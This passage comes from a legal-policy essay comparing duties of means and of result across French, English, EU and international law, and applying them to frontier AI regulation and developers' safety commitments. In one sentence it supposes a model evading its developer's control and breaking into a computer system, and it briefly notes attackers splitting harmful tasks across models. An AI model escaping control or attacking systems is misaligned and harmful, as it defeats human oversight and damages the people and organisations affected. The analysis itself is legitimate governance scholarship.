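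Parliament divided the duty in a law of 4 March 2002. Under article L. 1142-1 of the Public Health Code, hospitals and clinics are liable for infections acquired during care unless they prove an external cause, while individual practitioners are liable only for fault. Doctors in private practice therefore returned to a duty of means. In 2016 the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether French statutes respect the constitution, upheld the difference. It reasoned that infections are more common in institutions, because of the patients they admit and the procedures they carry out, and that the law already requires institutions to organise infection control.

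Insurers had been withdrawing from medical liability, and Parliament decided in a second law, of 30 December 2002, that public funds would compensate for hospital infections that cause death or more than 25% permanent impairment. The public compensation office can recover the money from the hospital only if the hospital was at fault. A hospital that followed every hygiene rule therefore has to pay for a moderate infection but usually not for a fatal one.

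One reason to treat the worst harm most leniently is that a duty of result compensates victims only if the party that owes it can pay or find insurance. An AI catastrophe could cost more than any developer or insurer can cover. The French arrangement also shows that a law can impose a strict duty on an organisation without imposing it on the people who work there. A frontier developer controls its training runs, access rules and monitoring much as a hospital controls its operating theatres, whereas one engineer controls only a small part of them. The comparison is weaker for attacks that use a model, because they may involve people and computers unknown to the developer, while a hospital infection starts on the hospital's premises.

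### The wind farm and the faulty standard

English courts most readily find a duty of result when someone has promised a result in writing. The energy company E.ON hired the Danish contractor MT Højgaard to design and install the foundations of Robin Rigg, an offshore wind farm between Scotland and England. The contract required MT Højgaard to follow J101, an international standard for offshore wind turbines. One value in a J101 equation was wrong by a factor of about ten, which made the grouted joints between the steel parts of each foundation look far stronger than they were. The joints began to slip soon after completion, and the repairs cost about €26 million.

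According to Keating Chambers' *Fitness for Purpose*, the trial judge found that the contractor had not been negligent in designing the joints. It had used proper skill and followed the standard, as E.ON had asked. But under the technical requirements attached to the contract, the design also had to ensure a lifetime of 20 years, and the judge held the contractor liable for failing to achieve that.

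The Court of Appeal disagreed. Everyone in the industry expected contractors to follow J101 and knew that compliance did not guarantee 20 years of use. The judges thought that if E.ON had wanted so much more than the usual standard, it would have said so prominently. According to CMS's *MT Højgaard*, they complained that the relevant paragraphs were "tucked away" in the technical requirements and were "too slender a thread" to support a 20-year warranty.

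In 2017 the Supreme Court unanimously restored the first decision. *New Judgment* (Matrix Legal Support Service, 2017) reports that the foundations did not have a lifetime of 20 years and their design was not fit to ensure one, so the contractor was in breach on either reading of the clause. Lord Neuberger, who gave the leading judgment, saw no real conflict between following J101 and achieving 20 years. The contract described its technical requirements as minimum ones and made the contractor responsible for identifying where the design needed something more rigorous, so the contractor could comply with both by using J101 as a starting point. JD Supra's *Construction Contracts* gives two more reasons. A contractor that agrees to work to a particular design normally bears the risk that the design cannot meet the agreed criteria, and a promise of 20 years was neither improbable nor unbusinesslike.

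Of these cases, this one is the most worrying for a developer that relies on industry standards. Suppose a developer promises a government customer that its model will not reveal how to make a nerve agent, and agrees to test the model with a benchmark the customer specifies. If the benchmark has a scoring error and the model later reveals the method, the developer could be liable even though it ran the tests properly. Standards for testing AI models are much newer than those for offshore construction, so errors of this kind seem likely.

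Under *MT Højgaard*, the developer can still avoid this risk by promising only to carry out the tests with reasonable skill. The Supreme Court enforced what the contractor had agreed to and did not say that builders in general must guarantee results. The judgment therefore does little to help victims of an AI catastrophe who have no contract with the developer. A legislature could achieve the same effect by requiring both a particular test and a particular outcome, but it would have to make clear that passing the test is not a defence.

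### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

The European Commission tried to establish that British employers owed a duty of result under European Union law. A 1989 directive on workplace safety requires employers to "ensure" their workers' safety and health in everything to do with the job. The United Kingdom's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires much the same, but only "so far as is reasonably practicable". According to Thompsons' *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom*, the Commission objected that an employer could escape liability by showing that the money, time or trouble a safety measure required would have been "grossly disproportionate" to the risk.

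The Commission relied on the directive's structure as well as the word "ensure". The directive lets member states limit an employer's responsibility for unusual and unforeseeable events outside its control, and for exceptional events whose consequences it could not have avoided even with all due care. In the Commission's view, an employer was therefore responsible for any other harm to its workers. This was in effect a duty of result with an excuse for force majeure, and the British qualifier added an excuse based on cost.

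In case C-127/05, the European Court of Justice (2007) dismissed the Commission's claim. It held that the directive states a general duty of safety without specifying any form of liability, and does not require countries to make employers liable without fault. It would not infer such liability from the provision on unforeseeable events. The Commission therefore had to show that the British qualifier made the duty itself too weak. McDonald reports in *Being reasonable* that the court found the Commission's argument neither clear enough nor sufficiently based on evidence. The Commission had objected to the qualifier without showing that British courts applied it in a way that gave workers less protection than the directive required.

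The judgment therefore did not approve every way of weighing safety against cost. McDonald notes that the court's adviser, Advocate General Mengozzi, also recommended dismissing the case but took a narrower view of the excuses the qualifier should allow. The judgment also left countries free to be stricter. The French Labour Code implements the same directive, and French courts had been citing it to support a duty of result. They kept doing so for eight years after Britain won the case.

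The case shows that the word "ensure" in an AI statute may not be enough to create a duty of result. A developer under the British formula would still face a demanding duty. Section 40 of the 1974 Act requires an employer facing prosecution to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. Evidence that competitors took the same precautions would help a developer's defence, but it would not be decisive if a better safeguard was available at a proportionate cost.

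### What moved the courts

The party's control over the source of danger explains much of the change in how French courts treat these duties. Eternit ran the factory where its workers breathed asbestos dust, and a hospital runs its operating theatres. Judges became more lenient after they had extended the employer's duty to harassment between colleagues and the psychological effects of a terrorist attack, which an employer controls much less. But control cannot explain the EDF ruling, since the asbestos was in the company's own power station. By then the court apparently preferred one rule for all workplace risks and had come to see an employer's precautions as relevant.

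The need to compensate victims also pushed French judges strongly towards duties of result, because the existing routes to compensation were so poor. Asbestos victims received only fixed payments unless they could prove an exceptionally grave fault, and infected patients had to prove a lapse in hygiene that they could not have seen. Once public money was available for the worst infections, Parliament could relieve hospitals of part of the burden and patients would still be compensated. A country with a compensation fund for AI catastrophes would similarly have less reason to impose a duty of result on developers for the victims' sake.

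In *MT Højgaard*, by contrast, the victim was a large energy company that could protect its own interests, and the court decided the case on the promise alone. A court has little room to substitute reasonable care when the promise contains a specific figure such as 20 years. It has much more room with general words such as "ensure safety", which the European judges were unwilling to read as imposing liability without fault.

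When judges and legislators retreated from a pure duty of result, they seldom returned the burden of proof to the victim. A French employer must prove that it took the required measures, and a British employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Only individual French practitioners regained the full protection of a duty of means. A frontier developer resembles the employers more than a doctor working alone, so even a sympathetic court would probably expect it to prove that it had taken care.

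## Due diligence: how international law judges a state's duty to prevent harm

Employers and hospitals answer mainly for what happens on their own premises, but a state has to prevent harm by people and companies it does not run. International courts therefore usually give it a duty of conduct, with due diligence as the standard of care. ITLOS (2024), the climate change opinion of the law-of-the-sea tribunal in Hamburg, explains that when private companies do most of the polluting, it would be unreasonable to hold a careful state responsible simply because pollution occurred (para. 236). The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, added in its own 2025 climate opinion that a state is responsible for failing to regulate private actors, even without proof that they were acting on its behalf (para. 428).

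Due diligence is much older than climate law. During the American Civil War, a private shipyard near Liverpool built the *Alabama*, which destroyed Northern merchant ships after British officials failed to stop her leaving port. In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva held that Britain, as a neutral country, had failed to use due diligence, and awarded the United States $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and two other raiders. Ridings, in *La diligence due en droit international*, traces the duty to disputes like this one about neutrality and the protection of foreigners. A government that hosts a frontier developer is in a similar position, since a private firm on its territory is building something that others could use against a third country.

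### From minefields to the seabed

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. Nobody could prove who had laid the mines. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible, because Albania watched the strait so closely that it must have known about the mines, and it had warned nobody. The Court stated that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights (p. 22). Ridings points out that the word "knowingly" appears in the English text but not in the French. Courts have since focused more on what a government should have done than on what it knew.

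*Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007) concerned the massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995. The Court found that Serbia had not committed genocide but had broken its duty to prevent it, because it had great influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and did nothing. In paragraph 430 the Court called this duty an obligation of conduct. A state must use all means reasonably available to it, but it need not succeed. The more influence it has over the people likely to do the harm, the more it must do. It cannot defend itself by arguing that its efforts would have failed.

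The Court added in paragraph 431 that a state breaks this duty only if genocide actually takes place. A careful state therefore meets the duty whatever happens, as under any duty of conduct, but a careless state also meets it if no genocide occurs, a pattern missing from the earlier table of careful and careless developers. Ridings reports that James Crawford, the Australian lawyer who completed the United Nations' articles on state responsibility, drew a general distinction between duties of due diligence and duties of prevention. A state can break a duty of due diligence by inaction alone, but it breaks a duty of prevention only if it fails to act and the event also occurs. A statute that tells developers to "take reasonable care to prevent" a catastrophe could therefore leave a regulator powerless until the catastrophe happens, unless the statute specifies that carelessness alone is a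 breach.

*Pulp Mills* (2010) shows how a duty of conduct can include strict requirements. Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina without first notifying the joint river commission. The Court found that this broke Uruguay's procedural duties, but Argentina failed to prove that Uruguay had been careless about pollution, and won only a declaration. Under paragraph 197, due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them and monitor private operators. Under paragraph 204, it also requires a state to assess the environmental impact of any project that may do significant harm across a border. A state that omits the assessment is therefore in breach even if the project causes no harm. Paragraph 205 lets each state decide in its own law what the assessment must contain.

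A year later, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of ITLOS advised on what a state owes when it sponsors a private company to explore the deep seabed. Nauru had prompted the request because it feared it could not pay for a serious accident. The Chamber said the state has a duty "to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost" (para. 110). It called due diligence a "variable concept" that is stricter for riskier activities and can change as knowledge grows (para. 117). It also made precaution part of the standard, so a state that disregards plausible signs of danger is not diligent, even if the science is incomplete (para. 131).

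### How strict the standard can become

The two climate opinions brought these rulings together. ITLOS interpreted a treaty article that requires states to take "all measures" necessary to prevent marine pollution. Some governments argued that this was a duty of result, at least for adopting the measures. Others proposed a duty of result for a government's own activities and due diligence for private ones. In paragraph 238, the tribunal accepted that the article names both the conduct and its goal, and held that the type of duty depends on whether the text requires states to reach that goal. It concluded that the text requires states only to take the measures needed to pursue it.

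Due diligence is still a heavy burden. In its climate change opinion, the International Court of Justice held that the standard rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm (para. 275). It called the required diligence "stringent" because the scientific evidence on climate change is so strong (para. 138). It also rejected the assumption that duties of result are always more onerous than duties of conduct (para. 175). Tunc made the same point about civil law by comparing the surgeon's duty with the haulier's.

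For frontier AI, severity and probability may call for different levels of care. Experts disagree about how likely a model is to contribute to mass deaths, but few would dispute how serious that would be. The Court did not say how to combine the two. Multiplying them would treat a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of killing 10,000 people the same as ten certain deaths a year, which would justify considerable care. Precaution also means that a government cannot wait for the probability to become certain. The doubts about biological weapons that led several developers to add safeguards in 2025 gave their governments a plausible sign of danger.

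The role of a state's capacity is harder to settle. The Court held in paragraphs 290 to 292 that richer and technically stronger states must do more, although poorer states must still use all the means they have. The Seabed Disputes Chamber was more wary of giving poorer states lighter duties, warning in paragraph 159 that companies might then set up in "sponsoring States of convenience". The Chamber's concern seems more relevant to AI, because companies can put data centres in whichever country offers cheap electricity and weak supervision, and a dangerous model is just as dangerous in a country with few inspectors.

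### Submitting a climate plan and achieving it

Under the Paris Agreement, every country must prepare a national climate plan, submit it and keep it up to date. The International Court of Justice classified this as an obligation of result in paragraph 235. A country that submits nothing is in breach, even if its officials worked hard on a draft. But under paragraphs 251 to 253, carrying out the plan is an obligation of conduct. The country must take measures reasonably capable of meeting its targets and enforce them with due diligence, but it does not guarantee meeting those targets.

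The Court rejected several governments' argument that they could decide for themselves what their plans contain. It held that submitting a plan as a formality is not enough (para. 236) and that each country must use stringent diligence to make its plan as ambitious as possible (paras. 245–249). Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025) regards this as a major finding, because many lawyers had thought the content of the plans was voluntary.

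The Court also held that the plans together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. No country can achieve that alone, so if the plans fall short, it is difficult to say which countries are in breach. The diligence requirement avoids this problem because a court can compare each country's plan with what that country could have done.

The same three questions arise when a law requires a developer to publish a safety framework. Publishing one is an obligation of result, while following it carefully is an obligation of conduct. Someone must also judge whether the framework is good enough, because otherwise a developer could write a vague one and comply by doing very little. The Court dealt with the same problem by applying a standard of care to writing the plan as well as to carrying it out.

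### Ago's version of the distinction

In the 1970s the distinction between conduct and result nearly became part of the general law of state responsibility, though in a form very different from the one in French law. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, had asked the Italian jurist Roberto Ago to draft rules on when a state breaks an international obligation. His draft article 20 covered obligations to follow a particular course of conduct, article 21 covered obligations to achieve a specified result, and article 23 covered obligations to prevent an event.

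Civil lawyers classify obligations by whether the debtor owes effort or success, whereas Ago classified them by whether the rule specifies the means. He used "obligation of conduct" for a treaty rule that requires a state to pass a particular law or forbids its police to enter an embassy. He used "obligation of result" for a rule that sets a goal and lets the state choose how to reach it. His distinction is close to the one between means and ends that the National Academies committee used to sort safety rules.

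Ago's labels are often the opposite of the civil-law ones when applied to AI. Suppose a rule requires developers to run a specific test for biological weapons knowledge. A Belgian judge would call this an obligation of result, because a sincere attempt would not satisfy it. Ago would have called it an obligation of conduct, because it prescribes the means. Now suppose a rule requires developers to prevent cyberattacks by any method they choose. The judge might well call this an obligation of means, but Ago treated prevention as a kind of result, which a state failed to achieve only if the event occurred.

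In 1999, the French international lawyer Paul-Marie Dupuy objected that Ago's scheme borrowed terms from civil law and nearly reversed their meaning. A party meets a civil-law obligation of means by trying hard enough, but Ago's obligations of conduct gave the state no choice of method and did not excuse it if it tried and failed.

Crawford, who had taken over the project by then, also urged caution, and the Commission dropped the classification when it revised the draft. The articles it adopted in 2001 set out what follows when a state breaks an obligation, and leave each treaty or customary rule to determine what the state had to do. According to Ridings, the Commission placed due diligence among the rules that define states' obligations, as a standard that varies with the context. The labels also had little practical use, since they did not determine who had to prove fault, as the civil-law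 labels did.

One part of his scheme survived in Article 14 of the 2001 articles, under which a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event occurs. The Court relied on that article in *Bosnia v. Serbia*. Judges also still use "conduct" and "result" in the civil-law sense, though with less conviction than French courts. In *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, Foster suspects that the judges who wrote the 2025 opinion disagree about how useful the distinction is, since they call it useful but not strict. She also finds a new implication in the opinion, that due diligence is the standard for every obligation of conduct. Earlier rulings had left room for other standards.

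### Is there a general duty of due diligence?

The climate opinions concern harm to the environment, which does not include a cyberattack on another country's hospitals or a fraud carried out by AI agents. A state injured in one of these ways would have to rely on a treaty, or on a general rule that obliges states to prevent harm from their territory. Lawyers disagree about whether such a general rule exists.

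When the United Nations General Assembly asked for the 2025 opinion, it referred to "the duty of due diligence" as if it were a separate duty. In Verfassungsblog's interpretation, the Court rejected that idea. On this view, due diligence only measures how well a state performs some other obligation, so a claimant has to identify that obligation first. Ridings is less sure, and asked in a lecture for LCIL, an international law centre at Cambridge, whether the Court had confined due diligence to a standard or opened the way to a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests.

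*Corfu Channel* is the best authority for a general duty, since the case did not concern the environment and the Court framed its rule broadly. But that rule covers acts "contrary to the rights of other States", and lawyers disagree about how far it reaches private crime online. In 2015 a United Nations expert group agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations, but only as a voluntary norm. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm do not resolve the uncertainty either. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* notes that article 3 requires best efforts and no guarantee, which would suit AI reasonably well, but the Commission had limited the project to physical harm to the environment.

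French and Stephens (2014), in *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*, tried to establish whether due diligence has a common core of meaning across different fields of law. The International Law Association group later stopped work, which Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal*, attributes to the lack of a workable method for comparing the fields.

The International Law Commission added due diligence to its programme in 2025 and appointed Ridings to lead the work, according to its *Due diligence in international law*. In her original proposal, she named the development of AI as one of the new fields where due diligence is relevant. Members debated her first report in July 2026. Oyarzábal, a Commission member, warned against treating environmental law as a template for everything else. He proposed a broad rule against allowing harmful activities as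 the foundation. The environmental duty of prevention would be one application of that rule, and due diligence would be the test of compliance. If the Commission adopted something similar and states accepted it, a country harmed by a foreign AI model would have a much clearer basis for a claim.

### A state that hosts frontier developers

If a general duty exists, or a treaty creates one for AI, the 2025 climate opinion gives a fair idea of what a host state would have to do.

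| Part of the standard | Paragraphs of the 2025 opinion | Equivalent for a state that hosts frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, enforcement and monitoring of private operators | 281–282 | Pass safety rules for developers and give a regulator the staff and powers to enforce them |
| Active search for scientific information | 283–284 | Test models itself, obtain developers' test results and tighten the rules as evidence improves |
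| Use of available technology and current standards | 286–287 | Require safeguards that already exist and work at a reasonable cost |
| Precaution | 293–294 | Act on plausible signs of a dangerous capability without waiting for proof |
| Impact assessment | 295–298 | Require a risk assessment before a large training run or release |
| Notice and consultation | 299 | Warn other governments about a model or stolen model file that could harm them |

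A government that exercised due diligence would not have broken international law, even if a catastrophe began on its territory. But a government could be in breach although every developer obeyed its statutes, if those statutes were too weak or nobody enforced them.

A claim against a host state would face serious obstacles, beginning with finding a court that could hear it. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states consent. Neither the United States nor China, where most frontier developers are based, accepts its compulsory jurisdiction. The General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change, but such opinions are not binding and do not award compensation.

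The claimant would then have to show how much diligence the host state owed. On climate, the judges could rely on the United Nations climate panel for the science and on the Paris Agreement for an agreed temperature limit. Foster notes that in paragraph 315 they placed the "full burden" of proof on a state that stays outside the climate treaties and does not cooperate in an equivalent way. She wonders whether this reverses the usual burden. AI has an international scientific report, but it has no agreed limit on risk and no treaty that could serve as the benchmark for shifting the burden in this way.

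Causation would be even harder to prove. Attackers could split a task into innocent-looking requests and spread them over models from several countries. Even if the claimant traced the attack to one model, it would have to show that better regulation would have stopped the attack. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the Court found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide and could not excuse itself by arguing that its efforts would have been useless. But the Court awarded no compensation, because Bosnia could not show with enough certainty that Serbian action would have prevented the massacre.

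The host state would hold the evidence, but *Corfu Channel* offers a claimant some help. In that case, the Court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the area. A claimant might similarly use a published safety report, a regulator's letter or a warning from another government to show what the host state should have known.

A treaty could remove some of these obstacles. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires its parties to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A party with no such measures would be in breach, but the convention does not require it to guarantee that AI will do no harm. The convention lets each party choose how to address risks from private companies, and it exempts national defence. Some researchers propose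 a much stricter treaty that would cap the computing power used in training and verify compliance by tracking AI chips. If that treaty required each state to ensure that nobody on its territory exceeded the cap, it would impose a duty of result about training. Compliance with that duty would be far easier to judge than compliance with a duty to prevent catastrophes, because inspectors could check the chips before any harm occurred.

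### What carries over to companies

The International Law Commission has deliberately left companies out of its project on due diligence. Ridings explains that corporate due diligence often means a process for identifying and managing the risks of a firm's own business, while a state's duty mostly concerns what others do. Oyarzábal doubts that anyone can clearly separate the two, since governments increasingly fulfil their duty by supervising companies.

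Much of the due diligence standard would suit AI developers. Like a state, a developer can look for dangers instead of waiting for reports, take more care with more capable models, and update its precautions when researchers discover a new attack. A statute could follow *Pulp Mills* by requiring developers to take reasonable care and treating a missing risk assessment as a breach in itself.

The reason for excusing careful states is less convincing for companies. A state did not create the people on its territory and cannot watch all of them. A developer whose customers misuse its model is in a somewhat similar position, because it cannot control everyone who types a request. But when a model evades its developer's control and breaks into a computer system, no independent person caused the harm. In that case, the developer is more like a government whose own officials caused the damage than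 one that failed to restrain a private polluter, because it trained the model and decided where to run it.

Allowances for limited capacity do not transfer well to AI developers either. A poor state that lacks inspectors must still govern its territory, but a small developer that cannot afford proper tests can decide not to train or release a dangerous model. Negligence law likewise does not lower the standard for professionals who are short of money.

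Due diligence also leaves a government free to choose which kind of duty to impose on developers. It could require them to take reasonable care, or make them liable for every catastrophe their models cause. Either approach could satisfy the government's duty to other states if the rules could reduce the risk and the government enforced them.

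## What frontier AI rules now require

Governments have so far made little use of that freedom. No frontier AI law in the European Union, California or New York requires a developer to ensure that its models never contribute to a catastrophe, and neither do the main bills in Congress or the developers' own policies. The strict duties in these texts mostly concern documents. A developer must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and, in the American laws, follow the framework it has published. Any duties to reduce the danger itself are duties of conduct. Some proposals from 2026 would go further by letting a government block a model whose assessed risk is too high, however careful the developer has been.

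### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025 to companies that supply general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Its definition of systemic risk covers large-scale effects that come from a model's advanced capabilities, including foreseeable harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights, but sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

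These companies must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Evaluation and reporting are duties of result. A company that runs no adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, is in breach even if it meant to run them. The quality of the tests is judged by a standard of care, because they must reflect the state of the art.

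The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring safety in its duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". Mitigating a risk means reducing it, and the article sets no level that the company must reach. *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives risk-management policies as an example of what companies should put in place, which is a duty of conduct. The European Court of Justice declined to infer liability without fault from the word "ensure" in the workplace safety directive, so it is unlikely to infer it from "mitigate".

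The security duty requires companies to ensure an "adequate" level of protection. This looks stricter, but thieves can defeat adequate protection. In 2023 the same court interpreted a similar data-protection rule and held that a successful hack did not by itself prove that the victim's security had been inadequate.

### When the European code treats a risk as acceptable

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with article 55. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

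The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on systemic risk, requires each signatory to adopt a state-of-the-art safety framework. The framework is meant to ensure that the systemic risks from the company's models are "acceptable", but each company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, usually a series of risk tiers. It must justify these criteria and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. For biological weapons, the lowest tier might cover models that help no more than a search engine does, while a higher tier might cover models that could guide a novice through the whole process.

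Before putting a model on the market, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each of them and decides whether they are acceptable under its criteria. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts the assessment again. It may go ahead only when it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

The commitment contains both a duty to guarantee an outcome and a duty of best efforts. A company breaks the commitment if it releases a model that fails the company's own criteria, however hard it worked on the safeguards. When choosing those criteria and measuring the risk, the company's duty is to take care. If a model passes and later contributes to a catastrophe, that alone does not mean the company has broken the code. The dispute would be about whether its criteria were too lax or its assessment careless. Under the code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing,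 which fits this reading.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the process far more demanding than current industry practice. The weakness of the process is that companies set the criteria they have to meet, so a great deal depends on the officials who review those criteria. The experts who led the drafting recommended expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people and warned that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier.

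The Commission could not enforce article 55 in the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since the same date it has also been able to impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website.

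### California's change from assurance to care

California came close to regulating the risk itself in 2024. According to a later California Legislature analysis, Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 aimed "to prevent the potential catastrophic harms that many experts have warned of". Earlier versions required a developer to have "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. In August 2024 Wiener replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed such a risk.

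Whether a developer has taken reasonable care depends on what it does, while reasonable assurance depends on what it has good grounds to believe about its model. Suppose tests cannot rule out that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and the developer adds the best safeguards available. The developer may well have taken reasonable care, unless a prudent company would have held the model back. But it might still lack reasonable assurance, because it has no good evidence that the safeguards are enough. The earlier wording required assurance, so a lack of scientific evidence that a model was safe counted against releasing it.

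Neither wording required a developer to guarantee that no catastrophe would occur. The earlier text stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

The amended bill also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Compliance depended on the model's risk rather than the developer's effort, so a developer that tested carefully but misjudged the result could have broken the rule. The word "unreasonable" would have softened the rule, since a court would probably have considered what precautions were available. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

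### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed their recommendations. The legislature's analysis describes it as "much narrower than its predecessor" and focused on transparency. The law took effect in January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties: publishing a safety framework, publishing a report before releasing a new model, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and reporting critical safety incidents.

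The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, and to comply with it. The duties to publish and comply are both duties of result. The rule against false or misleading statements is more lenient, since it exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

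SB 53 requires a developer to describe in its framework how it approaches reducing catastrophic risk, and then to do what it described. It contains no separate duty to reduce that risk. A developer that skips its tests to meet a launch date therefore breaches SB 53 only if it promised those tests in its framework. The statute treats harm from a catastrophe as one kind of critical safety incident, which the developer must normally report within 15 days, but the harm is not in itself a breach.

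New York made a similar change within a single bill. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments, modelled on SB 53, that removed the ban. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

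California and New York have each considered a rule against releasing a model that is too dangerous, but neither has enacted one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, classes the laws they did enact as transparency legislation, along with Illinois's SB 315, in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic supported all three.

### What developers have promised

These laws require a developer to follow its own framework, so the framework's wording partly determines how strict the developer's legal duty is. If the developer commits to releasing no model above a certain test score until specified safeguards are in place, it owes a result. If it says only that it aims to manage risk responsibly, a regulator would struggle to prove any breach. The developer can also change the wording. In California, it must publish a material change within 30 days and justify it, but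 it does not need the state's approval.

The early voluntary promises were strict. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. According to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company had to move to a higher standard of safeguards when a model reached a defined capability, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies jointly promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

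These were promises of a result, namely adequate safeguards rather than the absence of harm. They also committed a company to stop even if its competitors continued. OpenAI loosened its policy in April 2025 by reserving the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic made a bigger change on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company no longer promises to halt on its own whenever its safeguards fall short. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors, and the promise to delay development now depends partly on whether Anthropic believes it is leading the field. In the July version, Anthropic calls the policy a "voluntary framework" and describes how it will "aim to make sure" that the benefits of its models exceed their costs, which is at most a promise of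 conduct.

Anthropic justified the change mainly by arguing that a careful company achieves little by stopping alone while less careful ones continue. The argument is serious and applies to any strict promise that only one company makes, but it also shows how little outsiders can rely on such promises. Anthropic published five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. It keeps a separate compliance framework for California, so rewriting the voluntary policy did not by itself change what SB 53 required of the company.

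### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would create national versions of California's duties and stop states from imposing their own. The bill was introduced as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and was still in committee in September. Large developers would have to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Violators would pay up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

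The bill also defines how safe a model should be, which SB 53 does not. Safeguards are "acceptable" when the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This can be more lenient than reasonable care. Suppose a model offers $50 billion in expected benefits and has a 3% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. Its safeguards are acceptable because the expected damage is $30 billion, less than the benefits. Now suppose another $1 million safeguard would reduce the chance of damage to 1%. A developer that left it out would still satisfy the definition, but it would almost certainly be negligent, because it saved $1 million by leaving $20 billion of expected damage in place.

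Very large developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether they meet this standard. If the verifier recommended changes, the developer would have to describe how it has responded or plans to respond. The bill does not expressly require the developer to reach the acceptable level, but it would require the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

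The bill holds the verifier to a stricter standard than the developer. The verifier's licence must be revoked if a model it verified falls short of the acceptable level, unless it can show that it identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and was ignored. A verifier that missed the problem loses its licence even if its work was careful. This is a duty of result about the adequacy of safeguards, but the only penalty is losing the licence, because the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits.

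The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Neither would require any fault by the developer. After receiving an order, the developer would owe a guaranteed outcome, which is to stop the activities the order covers. Violations could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violates the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

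### The Senate talks and Cantwell's framework

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill. It would require companies to design their products "with the goal of preventing" catastrophic risks, which would be a duty of conduct (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable steps and send government auditors to test products (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable.

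The bill would also let the government block models it considers unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in court. If the standard for blocking is how dangerous the model is, the bill would combine a duty of conduct with a result that the government can impose in particular cases. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill was also unlikely to pass, since President Trump had said existing powers were adequate.

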